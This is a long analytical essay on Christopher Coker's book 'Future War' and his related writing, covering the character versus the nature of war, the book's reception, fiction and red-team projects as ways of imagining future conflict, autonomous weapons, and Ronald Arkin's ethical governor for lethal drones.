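# Christopher Coker's "Future War" (2015): robots, cyber conflict and the human part in war

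## The book, its author and its reception

*Future War* is a 2015 book by Christopher Coker (1953–2023), a British scholar of international relations, about how people may fight wars in the coming decades. It covers drones and robots, soldiers wired into computer networks, conflict in cyberspace and in orbit, fighting in the poor and crowded cities of the developing world, and the chance of another war between great powers. Coker also asks whether humans will stay at the centre of war as machines take over more of the work. He expects the weapons, places and participants to keep changing but the nature of war to stay the same.

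Coker taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 1982 and continued to co-direct LSE IDEAS, its foreign-policy think tank, after retiring in 2019. He wrote 27 books, which Rune Henriksen sorts into three phases in *Christopher Coker – in memoriam*. Coker began with British and American foreign policy and the late Cold War. In the 1990s he turned to what war means to the people who fight it and what in the experience kept them at the front. In the third phase, which began with *Humane Warfare* (2001), Henriksen finds a more distinct personal voice. While most specialists spent the next two decades on Iraq and Afghanistan, Coker distrusted the promises of counterinsurgency and focused on China and military technology.

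*Future War* continues an argument with military technologists that was already more than ten years old. In *Waging War Without Warriors?* (2002), Coker objected to the belief that robots and smart bombs would make war more humane. He thought that technicians and machines, emotionally detached from the fighting, would put people out of touch with their own humanity. *Warrior Geeks* (2013) developed this argument by contrasting "geeks", scientific reductionists who want war to be purely an instrument, with "Greeks", the heirs of a classical tradition that values the soldier's inner life. Antoine Bousquet, a lecturer in international politics, reviewed the book in Global Policy's *Book Review*. He summarised its thesis as the claim that armed forces are using genetics, neuroscience, drugs and artificial intelligence to make soldiers compliant and predictable, and that we may lose our humanity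 if they ever succeed. Bousquet added that Coker wanted to reconcile the two camps and knew the science well.

LSE's publication list, *Coker, Christopher*, has six books from 2013 to 2017, including *Future War* and, also from 2015, *The Improbable War*, on conflict between the United States and China. In his last major statement, *Why War?* (2021), Coker applied to war the questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen had devised for explaining animal behaviour: where a behaviour comes from, what mechanisms drive it, how it evolved and what it is for. According to the *Daily Telegraph* obituary that his old school reprinted as *Professor Christopher Coker (1966-1972)*, he concluded that the human capacity for war would last until humans reached the end of their evolutionary road, even as artificial intelligence and robotics pushed human agency aside.

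*Future War* (2015) is just under 250 pages long. It opens with a foreword by H. R. McMaster, a US Army general who later served as Donald Trump's national security adviser, and an introduction, "Who Owns the Future?". The six chapters are "Future-gazing", "Future Past", "The Rise of the Machines", "The Moral Maze", "Killing Zone" and "Beyond 2035". Coker begins the first chapter by asking how far ahead a forecaster means to look, and whether fiction, futurology or scientific modelling is the best way to imagine the future. He leans towards fiction.

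### What changes in war and what does not

Coker introduces the thesis of *Future War* early and almost as an aside, while discussing a claim about drones. In October 2007 Barry McCaffrey, an American general, wrote a memorandum welcoming the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. He called them a hundred-year leap ahead and said that they "fundamentally change the nature of war". Coker finds so many faults in this claim that he hardly knows where to start. He mentions a distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* (1832) is still the standard work of military theory, but sets it aside for the moment. The distinction is between the character of war, which is how people fight in a given time and place and is always changing, and its nature, which is what all wars have in common.

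One of Coker's stories illustrates the difference, though he tells it for another purpose. In 1911 an Italian airman threw grenades from a monoplane onto Turkish troops in North Africa. Many people thought it unsporting to kill an enemy who could not hit back. A week later Turkish soldiers shot down an Italian plane with rifles. Attack from the air was new and went on to transform how armies fight, so the character of war had changed. But the Italians were still using violence against opponents with a will of their own, who looked for a way to respond and soon found one. Clausewitz saw this contest of wills as part of war's nature, and the aeroplane did not change it.

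Coker sees nothing misguided in the idea that war's nature might change one day. He promises to investigate whether it will, then gives his answer in brackets: "Spoiler alert – it won't." He concedes that drones might radically change the character of war, especially at sea. He criticises McCaffrey for "present bias", an economists' term that he uses for mistaking the newest development for a lasting change.

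People easily confuse the character of war with its nature. The publisher describes *Future War* as an account of the trends "changing the nature and dynamics of armed conflict", a claim very close to one Coker denies.

Coker later put the claim more cautiously. In the abstract of his handbook chapter *Thinking about the Future of War* (2023), he concludes that artificial intelligence will once again change the character of war but that "it will be many years before it changes its nature". This is weaker than his 2015 position because it treats a change in war's nature as a matter of timing rather than ruling it out. A reader who wants to test Coker against events should know which of the two claims is being tested.

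### Why Coker expects war to last

The distinction alone does not explain why war should continue. The clearest source for that is an essay Coker sent to his publisher, Hurst, in July 2023, less than two months before he died. Coker (2023), in *Debating the Future of War*, describes three dimensions of war. Part of this vocabulary is older, since Bousquet's review shows Coker defending war's "existential and metaphysical elements" in 2013.

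The political dimension is the familiar one, in which governments and movements fight to get something. Coker thinks it is misguided to see politics as war's only root, because politics cannot explain war's appeal, resilience or presence in every culture.

The existential dimension is what fighting means to those who do it. Coker describes it as a kind of empowerment, material and spiritual, and suggests that it probably motivated many of the young men and women who went to Syria to fight for the Islamic State group. He also includes in this dimension the long habit of turning violence into art, from the *Iliad* to *Saving Private Ryan*. He expects immersive virtual reality to let people experience war in new ways.

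Coker calls sacrifice the metaphysical dimension of war, by which he means the willingness to die, not to kill. He writes that sacrifice makes war sacred to both soldiers and civilians. It is also a practical requirement, since neither states nor non-state actors (groups or firms that take part in conflict without being governments) could wage war without people ready to put themselves in danger. He cites Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion of 2022 as the clearest evidence.

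Coker does not spell out how the three dimensions lead to his forecast, but he seems to reason that if war were only a tool of policy, governments would drop it once its losses outweighed its gains or something else worked better. If it also gives people power, meaning and a chance to be heroic, it can continue after it stops being useful as policy, because governments are not the only ones who want it. His main opponent here is the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *Enlightenment Now*, on Coker's reading, treats war as largely a thing of the past. Coker answers that in 1989 the world escaped only war between great powers, and only briefly. He relies on Wikipedia's lists for the wars of 2001 to 2019, which he says involved more than a hundred nations. He hopes events will prove Pinker right but doubts they will.

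Coker's argument is persuasive as an account of why people are drawn to war but weaker as a forecast. An appetite for danger and comradeship may explain why war never quite disappears, but it is little help in predicting how often wars will break out or how many people they will kill, and those who believe war is in decline care mostly about those numbers. Coker also cites the writer Rebecca Solnit on the joy that people often feel when they have survived a disaster and had the chance to show their heroic selves. This example tends to weaken his case, because if an earthquake can satisfy that need, the need does not depend on war.

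Sacrifice poses a harder problem. Coker makes the willingness to die a condition of waging war, but robots appeal to militaries because they let an army fight with little sacrifice. If one side, or both, sent only machines, the conflict would either be a war without the sacrifice Coker thought essential or not be war at all. In the second case, war's nature stays constant partly because his definition excludes the exceptions. Coker appears to have seen the difficulty. *Just Finished Reading* (2017), a pseudonymous reader's blog, reports that he imagines machines fighting machines with no place left for people, and that this raises the question of whether it would still be war in any sense we would understand.

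### Reception

Most of the praise in print for *Future War* came from its publisher. The publisher's page has three endorsements, two of which also appeared under the heading "Advance Praise" on NetGalley, a site publishers use to send early copies to reviewers. Michael Evans of the Australian Defence College called the book a "stimulating interdisciplinary meditation". Steven Metz of the Strategic Studies Institute in Pennsylvania found it "breathtakingly erudite" and highlighted its picture of a future in which states no longer have a monopoly on war. In the third, the historian Michael Burleigh wrote that Coker "rescues the subject from technological fantasists".

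Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these are not verdicts, but they are useful as descriptions by people who know the field. Evans makes the most informative remark of the three. He writes that most students of future war are instrumentalists, meaning that they treat war as a means to an end, and that Coker reminds them of its existential side. Readers could already find the existential theme in the 2015 book, then, eight years before Coker's last essay. Metz ends by crediting Coker with the thought that the future is a choice and not a destiny, which Bousquet had already quoted from *Warrior Geeks*.

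Independent reviews are hard to find. None has surfaced from *International Affairs*, the *RUSI Journal* or *Survival*, where specialists usually debate books on strategy. The fullest review is Yassine Yahyaoui's *Has the Future War Started?* (2017), written in Arabic. Yahyaoui, a doctoral researcher in the history of religions at Sidi Mohamed Ben Abdellah University in Fez, answers the question in his title with a partial yes, because drones and self-guiding missiles are already in use. He credits Coker with dispelling technological determinism, the idea that inventions alone dictate what happens next, and with a serious purpose, which is to get people to think about the future so that they can prepare for it and shape it. He also likes the book's range of material, which includes strategy, science, novels, video games and television series.

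Yahyaoui's overall judgement is favourable but measured. He writes that Coker gives the reader no final answers, and that the book is valuable because it makes people think about the legal and moral sides of future war as well as the military and political ones. He thinks Coker poses some problems well, including whether engineers can design a conscience into a machine and what follows as governments lose power to citizens, companies and armed groups. His one direct criticism is that Coker's use of the roboticist Ronald Arkin on robot ethics is unconvincing.

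Yahyaoui's review is limited as evidence about the book. A good part of it is his own discussion of American drone strikes, in which he cites a count of 265 authorisations for targeted killing in two and a half years under Barack Obama, against 40 in eight years under George W. Bush. One passage of summary is close to a translation of the publisher's description, including the phrase about trends that change the nature of armed conflict. He concludes that advanced weapons will not protect Western countries from terrorism and that the real way to peace is justice and fair dealing. That may well be right, but it assumes that war has causes which better politics could remove. This fits poorly with Coker's view that war also has an existential dimension, which politics does not explain, and Yahyaoui does not address the disagreement.

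The blogger at *Just Finished Reading*, a much less authoritative source, had a similar impression. The blogger expected speculation about robots and space warfare but found a book mainly about how to think about future war. The blogger called it "quite a hard book to pin down" but still recommended it.

Reviewers were more critical of the books Coker published before and after *Future War*. Steve Redhead (2013), reviewing *Warrior Geeks* for *Times Higher Education*, admired Coker's learning and called the book fascinating, but complained that it accepts too many conflicting perspectives on power and its relation to military technology. Peter van den Dungen (2022), writing for the anti-war organisation World BEYOND War, was openly hostile to *Why War?* He quoted its assertions that humans are "inescapably violent" and will never escape war, and suggested that one answer to the title's question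 might be "because of views expressed in books like this!" He worries that telling people war is permanent helps to make it so, an objection with some force against Coker, who maintained that the future we imagine changes us in the present. Redhead's complaint probably applies to *Future War* too, since both of its independent readers found questions in it more readily than answers.

Scholarly assessment of Coker's work as a whole is recent. In September 2026 Hurst published *Coker on War*, edited by two of his former doctoral students, Michael John Williams and Christopher Ankersen. Its ten chapters include Antulio Echevarria on Coker and Clausewitz, Bousquet on the warrior, Ankersen on humanity and David Ucko on war as risk management. The publisher's description lists emerging technology among the book's themes. Several chapter titles echo those of Coker's other books, such as *The Improbable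 War* and *The Rise of the Civilizational State*, but none names *Future War*. Former students and colleagues wrote much of the volume, and the tone around it is warm. In a foreword quoted in LSE's *Book Launch*, his colleague Michael Cox predicts that Coker's reputation "can only rise as time passes". The historian Hew Strachan's endorsement is more qualified: "Sometimes infuriating but always illuminating".

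Bousquet gave the contributors' most substantial judgement on technology in 2013. He found Coker persuasive on why machines lack moral agency, and observed that *Warrior Geeks* offers no immediate remedy for the futures it warns about. He also described Coker's method as more a rigorous extrapolation from the more insistent features of the present than a prophecy. Two years later, in the first chapter of *Future War*, Coker explained at some length why extrapolation so often fails.

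## Science fiction and the limits of trend lines

Coker prefers fiction to scientific modelling because he believes, like the novelist Julian Barnes, whom he follows here, that fiction tells us how people live and how they lose their lives. He thinks this matters doubly in war, where we are always in danger of losing touch with our humanity. A model might estimate how many drones an army will own in 2035, but it doesn't help us imagine living under them.

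Coker quotes the psychoanalyst Stephen Grosz, who describes the future as an idea in our minds that shapes what we do now. On this view, a government that expects robot armies will start buying robots, and its rivals will notice.

Coker then turns to the American writer Ray Bradbury, who was once asked whether *Fahrenheit 451*, his novel about a society that burns books, was a prediction. Bradbury replied that he was trying to prevent the future, not predict it. Coker adopts this aim and adds the idea that we can "rehearse the future", a phrase he takes from a study of how officials and emergency workers act out disasters in advance. On this view, fiction makes a possible war vivid, readers react, and their reaction changes what happens. The argument doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, but it does assume that readers are able to act and have enough time to do so.

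### Acting before it is too late

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is a problem of timing. While a technology is new, governments can easily regulate it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Coker adds that the dilemma is worse when others are threatening to develop the same technology, since a government that waits for better information may fall behind.

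The historian Thomas Hughes uses the term "technological momentum" to explain why late changes to a technology are so difficult. Early on, engineers can still adjust a design and society can shape it. Later, the technology has infrastructure and commercial contracts around it, people have come to expect it, and it influences society more than the reverse.

Coker uses these ideas to explain, in half a sentence, why so many people want to ban "killer robots" while there is still time. This is the campaigners' name for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. His point reasonably explains the campaign's urgency, but it is a weak argument for a ban, because Collingridge's dilemma also makes early action difficult. If nobody knows which uses will do the most harm, the people drafting a ban have to guess what to prohibit. Fiction might help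 by giving them imagined consequences to consider while they lack real ones. Coker doesn't make this connection, but it may be the best use for fiction in his scheme.

Coker goes too far when he says that the dilemma and momentum together make up the "irreversible logic of 'progress'". Hughes offered momentum as a middle position between the view that technology drives society and the view that society freely chooses its technology. Coker's next pages also describe many technologies that stalled.

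### The case against trend lines

General McCaffrey's claim that drones were a hundred-year leap is Coker's main example of bad forecasting. Coker compares trend analysis to skimming stones across water. The stone skips until friction stops it, and a trend that looked long turns out to be short. Sometimes a trend dies away and takes off years later.

He calls McCaffrey's mistake present bias, but economists use that term for the extra weight people give to whatever they can have now. For example, many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. McCaffrey's error is closer to what psychologists call recency bias, because he gave too much weight to the latest thing.

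As evidence, Coker points to the gap between inventing a weapon and using it well. He relies on the military historian Jeremy Black, who thinks the important date is when military thinking changed to take advantage of a device. The Byzantines had a flame-thrower, but it did not return to the battlefield until the First World War, when submarines also became effective weapons. In 1861 an inventor produced a hand grenade that exploded on impact, but armies did not use it effectively until 1914. A drone first hit a target with a missile in 1971, but few people paid attention to drones until satellite navigation and better communications let them send back information at an unprecedented rate.

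Several dates in the chapter are wrong or doubtful:

| Event | Date in *Future War* | Better date |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine flame-thrower | Ninth century | 670s, for the first "Greek fire" |
| First submarine | 1796 | 1776 at the latest, when the American *Turtle* attacked a British ship |
| First balloon with an engine | 1870s | 1852, Henri Giffard's steam airship |
| Film of anarchists attacking St Paul's | 1909 | Probably 1911 |
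| Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* | 1990 | 1986 |

Most of these slips don't harm his argument. An earlier date for the submarine only lengthens the delay between its invention and its use. Coker's example of a technology that may not lead anywhere soon is nanotechnology, which *Engines of Creation* made famous. Correcting the book's date means that by 2015 the world had been waiting 29 years for the technology, not 25.

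The electromagnetic rail gun, which fires projectiles without explosives, illustrates his point. He wrote that such weapons might be the future of warfare, but also that a French scientist had patented the idea nearly a century earlier. The US Navy stopped funding its rail gun in 2021. In 2023, engineers were still trying to stop the gun from wearing itself out. The French Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2023*, an annual report on defence innovation, lists longer-lasting rails as a major result of a project that ended that year.

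McCaffrey could reasonably answer that a weapon can take a long time to become useful and still bring a great leap once it does. By 2007 the satellite links had arrived and American commanders were reorganising operations around drones, so on Black's test this may have been about the right moment to announce a change. Coker's examples show that people often announce revolutions too early, but not that McCaffrey did. The stronger objection to his memorandum is that he thought the nature of war had changed, when at most its character had.

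### Air war from 1903 to 1911

Coker's fullest example of failed imagination is the aeroplane. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, only eight years before the Italian grenade attack in North Africa. (The Turkish reply with rifles a week later is harder to confirm.) In between, H. G. Wells published *The War in the Air* (1908), in which a German fleet bombs New York with airships rather than aeroplanes. Coker points out that aeroplanes were only five years old at the time, while airships had been around for decades. He still thinks Wells got the future right more than most, and notes that Wells even imagined missiles launched from submarines.

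This is fair to Wells, but it undermines the contrast between fiction and trend lines, because Wells was extrapolating too. He took the flying machine with the longer record and projected it forward, as a military planner might have done. He saw better than others how people would use it. Coker also shows some of the excitement he criticises when, in the same passage, he calls 3-D-printed drones "the next quantum leap in airpower", a phrase that could have appeared in McCaffrey's memorandum.

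His most startling example is a British film that he dates to 1909. He writes that it showed anarchists crashing two biplanes into the dome of St Paul's Cathedral, long before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He doesn't name the film, but it is probably Walter Booth's *The Aerial Anarchists*, from 1911. Booth's 1909 film, *The Airship Destroyer*, is about an airship raid. The later date would make *The Aerial Anarchists* slightly less far-sighted, because armies were by then buying aeroplanes.

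Coker adds that nobody, including the anarchists of the time and the hijackers of the 1960s, gave the scenario any thought. This candid admission damages his case for fiction. The film didn't help anyone prevent or prepare for the 2001 attacks, and it looks prophetic only to people who know about them. Before the First World War, British writers also imagined invasions through a Channel tunnel and armies of German spies disguised as waiters, but nobody remembers those stories as predictions. With enough stories in circulation, a few will eventually resemble real events.

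### Freedman's record of failure

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, collected many failed forecasts in *The Future of War: A History* (2017), which covers about 150 years of mainly British and American predictions. Schake writes in *Book Review Roundtable* that Freedman found forecasters draw straight lines from current data and assume their enemies will respect the same norms as they do. They also expect one decisive battle, like the German victory over France at Sedan in 1870, but the winner is more often the side that can absorb a surprise attack and keep fighting.

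Novelists made the same mistake. *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), a story about a sudden German invasion, frightened British readers after France's defeat. But the war that came in 1914 was a long one of trenches and attrition. A review in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, also headed *The Future of War*, concludes that such stories usually reflect the society that produced them. The reviewer adds, in the novelists' defence, that most were not trying to forecast anything.

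Freedman therefore agrees with Coker about trend lines but gives less reason to trust fiction as an alternative. His history shows that novels are good evidence of what people feared but not of what was coming. Mike Gallagher, a congressman and former Marine, complained in the same roundtable that Freedman's book has too little on why forecasters fail and so gives policymakers little they can use. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who worked on the Pentagon's outreach to Silicon Valley, argued against Freedman that economic strength and superior technology largely explain who wins wars between great powers. If they are right, modelling has more merit than Coker allows. But they explain the American stalemates in Korea and Vietnam by saying that political leaders were unwilling to use all the technology they had, and the theory could be defended in the same way after almost any defeat.

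### Fiction as rehearsal

Coker's best reply is that counting hits and misses is the wrong test. He writes that exploring the future in our minds lets us learn from mistakes before we make them, "even if we are not very good at avoiding them". On this view, imagining a war can be useful even if that war never happens.

Judging stories about future war as rehearsal can excuse any story, because it may have helped to prevent a war that never happens, and if the war does happen, people should have listened. Rehearsal needs its own test, and the obvious one is whether anyone can point to a decision that would have been different without the story.

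Coker's review of *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole, shows how he judged fiction in practice. The novel imagines a world war that begins with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. China disables American satellites, and hidden code in replacement parts makes a fighter's anti-missile system attract missiles. The Americans fall back on their mothballed ships. In his review, *Imagining the Third World War*, Coker (2015) argues that such a novel "stands or falls" on its "technological savvy" rather than its characters or plot. He praises the pages of footnotes on military technology and approves of how the writers extrapolate from weapons already under development.

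In the first chapter of *Future War*, Coker prefers fiction because it tells the truth about life, but he describes *Ghost Fleet* as a set of trend lines with characters attached. He finds its politics the only weakness. In the novel, China attacks because a gas discovery allows it to, whereas Japan went to war in 1941 because it felt that it had to. Coker doubts that China would take such a gamble. He then wonders whether politics will have any role at all in a war fought at such speed, which is odd given his insistence that the nature of war won't change.

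Some stories do seem to have influenced decisions. Gallagher, drawing on Freedman, reports in the roundtable that *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel about an accidental nuclear war, prompted the strategist Thomas Schelling to develop his ideas for a communications link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963.

The influence of exercises is easier to trace than that of novels. Fayet and Férey (2023), in *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire*, describe a 1997 American exercise in which a National Security Agency team broke into the Defense Department's whole network in four days. The shock led to a presidential directive on cyber threats the following year. They also cite the war games that Ukraine's forces played in the summer of 2022 before their successful offensive at Kharkiv. In each of these cases, including *Red Alert*, people were looking for faults in an existing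 system or in a plan they were about to carry out, so they didn't have to imagine the world decades ahead.

### The novelists' results

Armed forces have nevertheless asked for fiction set further in the future. In 2023 Coker called science fiction the "filter that is missing" from the study of future war, and pointed to projects in France and Germany.

France launched its Red Team in 2019. According to minutes of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, about ten science-fiction writers, scriptwriters and illustrators worked with scientific experts to imagine threats to the country between 2030 and 2060. Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), explaining the project, admit that people make many errors when they try to look ahead. The project was meant to get round the habits of a hierarchy. Fayet and Férey explain that officers have similar training and depend on their superiors for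 promotion, so they tend to think alike and keep criticism to themselves. Michaud (2025), in *The French army's Red Team program*, describes the stories as a way of provoking soldiers into acting early so that the imagined dangers never arrive, which is almost exactly Bradbury's aim. He also asks whether such a paradoxical view of the future suits an organisation that wants to be efficient and pragmatic.

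The team produced eight scenarios over three seasons. In one, a Chinese brain implant gives people new skills instantly, and an armed movement uses it to turn civilians into fighters who overwhelm the French army in 2045.

The scenarios' effects are hard to determine. The Ministère des Armées, the French defence ministry, credits the team with helping to steer its work on innovation, but keeps some of that work confidential. Its *Bilan d'activités 2024* adds that officials used the scenarios as a basis for discussion and that the scenarios spread a spirit of innovation. Neither account names a weapon, budget or war plan that changed as a result. The most concrete link is to four doctoral theses that the ministry's innovation agency funded in 2023 under a scheme for risky ideas. Their topics could relate to a Red Team scenario but did not have to.

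The ministry evidently thought the experiment worthwhile, because it started a successor called RADAR. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024), the first event had students, engineers and company directors work on a crisis set in 2034. Ten years is still a long way ahead, but participants also had to identify France's present weaknesses, which is closer to the kind of rehearsal that has worked before.

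The stories may have had more influence on the public. Sangar (2025), in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, objects that they teach readers to see the army as a saviour. In one scenario, people withdraw into sealed virtual communities, civilian institutions can't cope, and soldiers restore a shared reality. The book of the first season was a bestseller, and much of the press coverage was glowing. Sangar studies the stories and their reception but does not measure whether they changed anyone's opinions. Still, if Coker is right that an imagined future changes the present, it matters who funds these stories.

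Germany's Project Cassandra, led by Jürgen Wertheimer, a literature professor at Tübingen, spent three years studying existing literature for the defence ministry. Coker misleadingly describes it as an exercise in which professors imagine future war. Wertheimer hypothesises that signs of a conflict appear in a region's books years before the violence. The Global Ethic Institute, which ran the project with the ministry, says researchers look at themes, censorship and how widely and intensely people respond to a text, and hope to get three to five years' warning.

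Most of the institute's published test cases were conflicts whose course the researchers already knew, including Kosovo from 1970 to 1999 and Boko Haram's insurgency in Nigeria from 2009 to 2019. These cases are open to the same objection as the film about St Paul's, since a reader who knows that a war broke out will find omens in the novels. A fair test would record warnings in advance and count the places where hostile books appeared and no war followed. Neither the project nor the institute includes such a count in its description of the work.

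Germany also pays for the modelling that Coker thought inferior to fiction. In Bundeswehr University Munich's *Only a sound data basis provides good forecasts* (2022), Carlo Masala, who manages a research centre on early crisis detection, describes automated methods for spotting signs of escalation. He says the centre does not aim to predict wars. Wertheimer's project has a similar disclaimer: "Literature is not clairvoyance."

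## Soldiers and intelligent machines

Besides *Future War* (2015), Coker wrote two essays on robots in war, one in 2013 and one in 2018. In *The Coming of ‘Killer Robots’*, Coker (2013) divided the work of war by level. People would still choose the aims (strategy) and plan the campaigns (operations). On the battlefield, soldiers would fight beside intelligent machines and might become redundant. He quoted the enthusiasts' case for robots: "They’re not afraid. They don’t forget their orders."

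Coker compared the arrival of robots to that of gunpowder but doubted predictions of how soon they would come. One US Army study had predicted robots running and walking on the battlefield by 2020, and another, from 2003, expected autonomous robots to be fully integrated there by 2025. Coker called progress in robotics "painfully slow". He was less careful about industry, opening his essay with the news that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, would have a million robots in its Chinese factories by 2015. The company missed that target by a wide margin.

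Five years later, Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, wrote that machines were ceasing to be tools and becoming collaborators. He never defines a collaborator, but his discussion of horses suggests what he means. A horse naturally runs from danger, and riders learned to turn that instinct into a charge. Horses let armies do things that people on foot could not, though a horse was not an agent in the way its rider was. By this comparison, a machine can be a collaborator long before it is a person's equal. Coker adds that armies may come to trust machines with tactical decisions, as soldiers trust each other.

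Coker's 2018 essay also weakens the division of labour he proposed in 2013. It describes a Pentagon office that wanted to give soldiers what video-game players already have, including software that predicts the enemy's next move and supplies detailed battle plans. Planning a battle is close to the work he had reserved for people, and even an unarmed machine could take it over.

### Two meanings of autonomy

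In 2013 Coker set a very demanding test for an autonomous system. It must be able to repair, maintain and reproduce itself, and to improve itself by learning. He thought some machines could do one of these things but none could do them all. For example, a communications network could repair itself but not reproduce, and a computer virus could reproduce but not learn.

Governments require much less than Coker does before they call a weapon autonomous. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, quote the US Defense Department's 2023 definition, under which such weapons, "once activated", can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Many warships carry a gun that meets this definition. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer classifies it as a threat, and the gun fires. The gun fails all four parts of Coker's test,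 because it can't clear its own jams, service itself, learn from its misses or build another gun.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin explains some of the confusion in his chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection on autonomous weapons from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. He writes that philosophers take autonomy to imply free will and moral agency, while roboticists only mean handing a decision to a machine that a person has programmed. Coker's test is closer to a biologist's definition of life than to either of these meanings. If governments adopted it, they would have no autonomous weapons to regulate. Yet Arkin cites a count of at least 30 countries that already had or were developing weapons able to use force without direct human supervision.

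Coker did not apply his own test consistently. Elsewhere in the 2013 essay he defined autonomous robots as ones that make their own decisions. In 2018 he equated autonomy with the authority to make decisions about life and death. The last definition is the most useful of the three, because an army can give that authority to a very simple machine.

### Drugs, implants and drone pilots

Enhancement means changing soldiers' abilities with drugs, implants, genetic methods or worn equipment. Coker's main example in 2018 was DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which he said planned to re-engineer soldiers through pharmacology, brain implants and molecular biology. With an implant, a soldier might receive information directly in the brain instead of reading it on a screen. Coker saw this merging of people and machines as one of three routes to a "post-human" condition. In the other two,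 people might direct their own evolution, or machines might replace them as the most intelligent species.

Coker wrote that soldiers would soon see the TALOS suit, a project inspired by the *Iron Man* films, but US Special Operations Command ended it in 2019 without a suit fit for close combat. He did not regard all such technology as a threat. He wrote that the bow had made war all-male because it required more upper-body strength than earlier spear-throwers, and that new technology was helping women return to war.

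In his most unsettling example, Coker writes that the military monitors drone pilots' brain rhythms, heart rate and eye movements to check that they are paying attention, and that it can "shut off" a pilot who seems too stressed and give control to someone else. He cites only a newspaper from June 2011, so he may have been describing an experiment rather than normal practice. If armies do work this way, people and machines already supervise each other.

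People also feared that killing remotely would make drone pilots detached from what they were doing, or cause "moral de-skilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. In his 2023 essay, Coker recalled these fears and declared "This hasn’t happened", but he offered no evidence.

To check his claim about de-skilling, researchers would have to test the crews' moral judgement, preferably at the start of their service and again some years later. Asking them how distressed they are would not be enough, since an operator might feel no distress either because a strike was justified or because killing had become routine.

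Coker's own worry in 2023 was broader. He saw a greater danger in people beginning to think like computers than in computers thinking for people, and warned that "the artificial intelligence we are creating may turn out to be our own".

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's answer to the problem of lethal robots is a layer of software called an ethical governor. He took the name from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running safely. The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the parts that carry them out. It can't start an attack, only allow, adjust or block one. Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated drone, which worked like this:

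1. The drone's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The sensors must have identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It checks a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules for that mission. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
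4. It looks for an obligation, which is an instruction that this kind of target must be attacked. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It picks a weapon and a release point. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for the point that would do the least unintended damage without breaking a prohibition. If the damage is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a weaker weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable it blocks the attack.

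In one test the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi parked to the south. The convoy was in the permitted zone, no prohibition ruled out attacking it, and the instructions required attacks on enemy convoys, so the governor went on to select a weapon. The drone carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. The designers had rated the bomb 90% effective against a small convoy and the missile 20%. The governor tried the bomb first. It rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor approved the strike because the limits for a target of this importance allowed a few civilian deaths.

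The programmers' choices put the people in the taxi at risk. By the designers' invented figures, the bomb endangered civilians up to 2,000 feet away and the missile only up to 20 feet. The governor never evaluated the missile, because the bomb was already within the limit. If the programmers had programmed the governor to start with the smallest weapon, or had given it a stricter limit, it might have spared the taxi or called off the strike.

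The simulation also left out the hardest part of the job, which is telling fighters from civilians in the confusion of battle. It gave the governor targets that the sensors had already identified with confidence, and Arkin's design assumes that sensors will eventually be able to make this distinction.

### Would robots behave better than soldiers?

Arkin claims only that robots may do better than people, not that they will be perfect. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it could also monitor the soldiers beside it and report any crimes. His best example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was diving. Arkin thinks engineers can build robots that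 don't distort new information to fit earlier assumptions.

Coker repeated much of this case in 2018 and added more human failings: revenge after heavy losses, racial hatred of the enemy, poor training, unclear orders and the pleasure some soldiers take in killing. He then wondered whether it was all wishful thinking. A "moral upgrade", he wrote, might be only as ethical as the programs people chose to give the machines. He also thought that a robot given enough authority could be extremely dangerous without being clever, and that the real danger might lie in passing more and more decisions to machines much less intelligent than we are.

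His point about programmers is correct, as the taxi example shows, but it doesn't refute Arkin. Lawyers and engineers who write rules in an office may produce better decisions than frightened soldiers under fire. Only a comparison would settle this, and the prototype's tests did not include human pilots. The worry about authority is more serious because it concerns the armies that would own the robots. A government that wanted fewer restrictions could loosen the limits or leave out the governor.

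Coker had made a deeper objection in *Warrior Geeks*. According to Bousquet's review in Global Policy, he argued that moral agency requires a body and the human capacities for emotion, empathy and imagination. Arkin agrees that robots are unlikely to be moral agents any time soon, but he wants them to break fewer rules, which they might do without moral agency. Coker's argument has more force on the question of responsibility, since a machine that isn't a moral agent can't be blamed for the deaths in the taxi.

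Arkin also appears in *Future War*, and Yahyaoui finds Coker unconvincing there. Yahyaoui objects that machines programmed in advance could cause chaos, because they lack human feeling and are hard to control, and that building ethics into them is difficult or even impossible. These objections apply more to Arkin than to Coker, who shared several of them. Yahyaoui also gives no argument that building ethics into machines is impossible. Arkin concedes in the UNODA volume that it is difficult, noting that ethical rules are usually abstract and often conflict.

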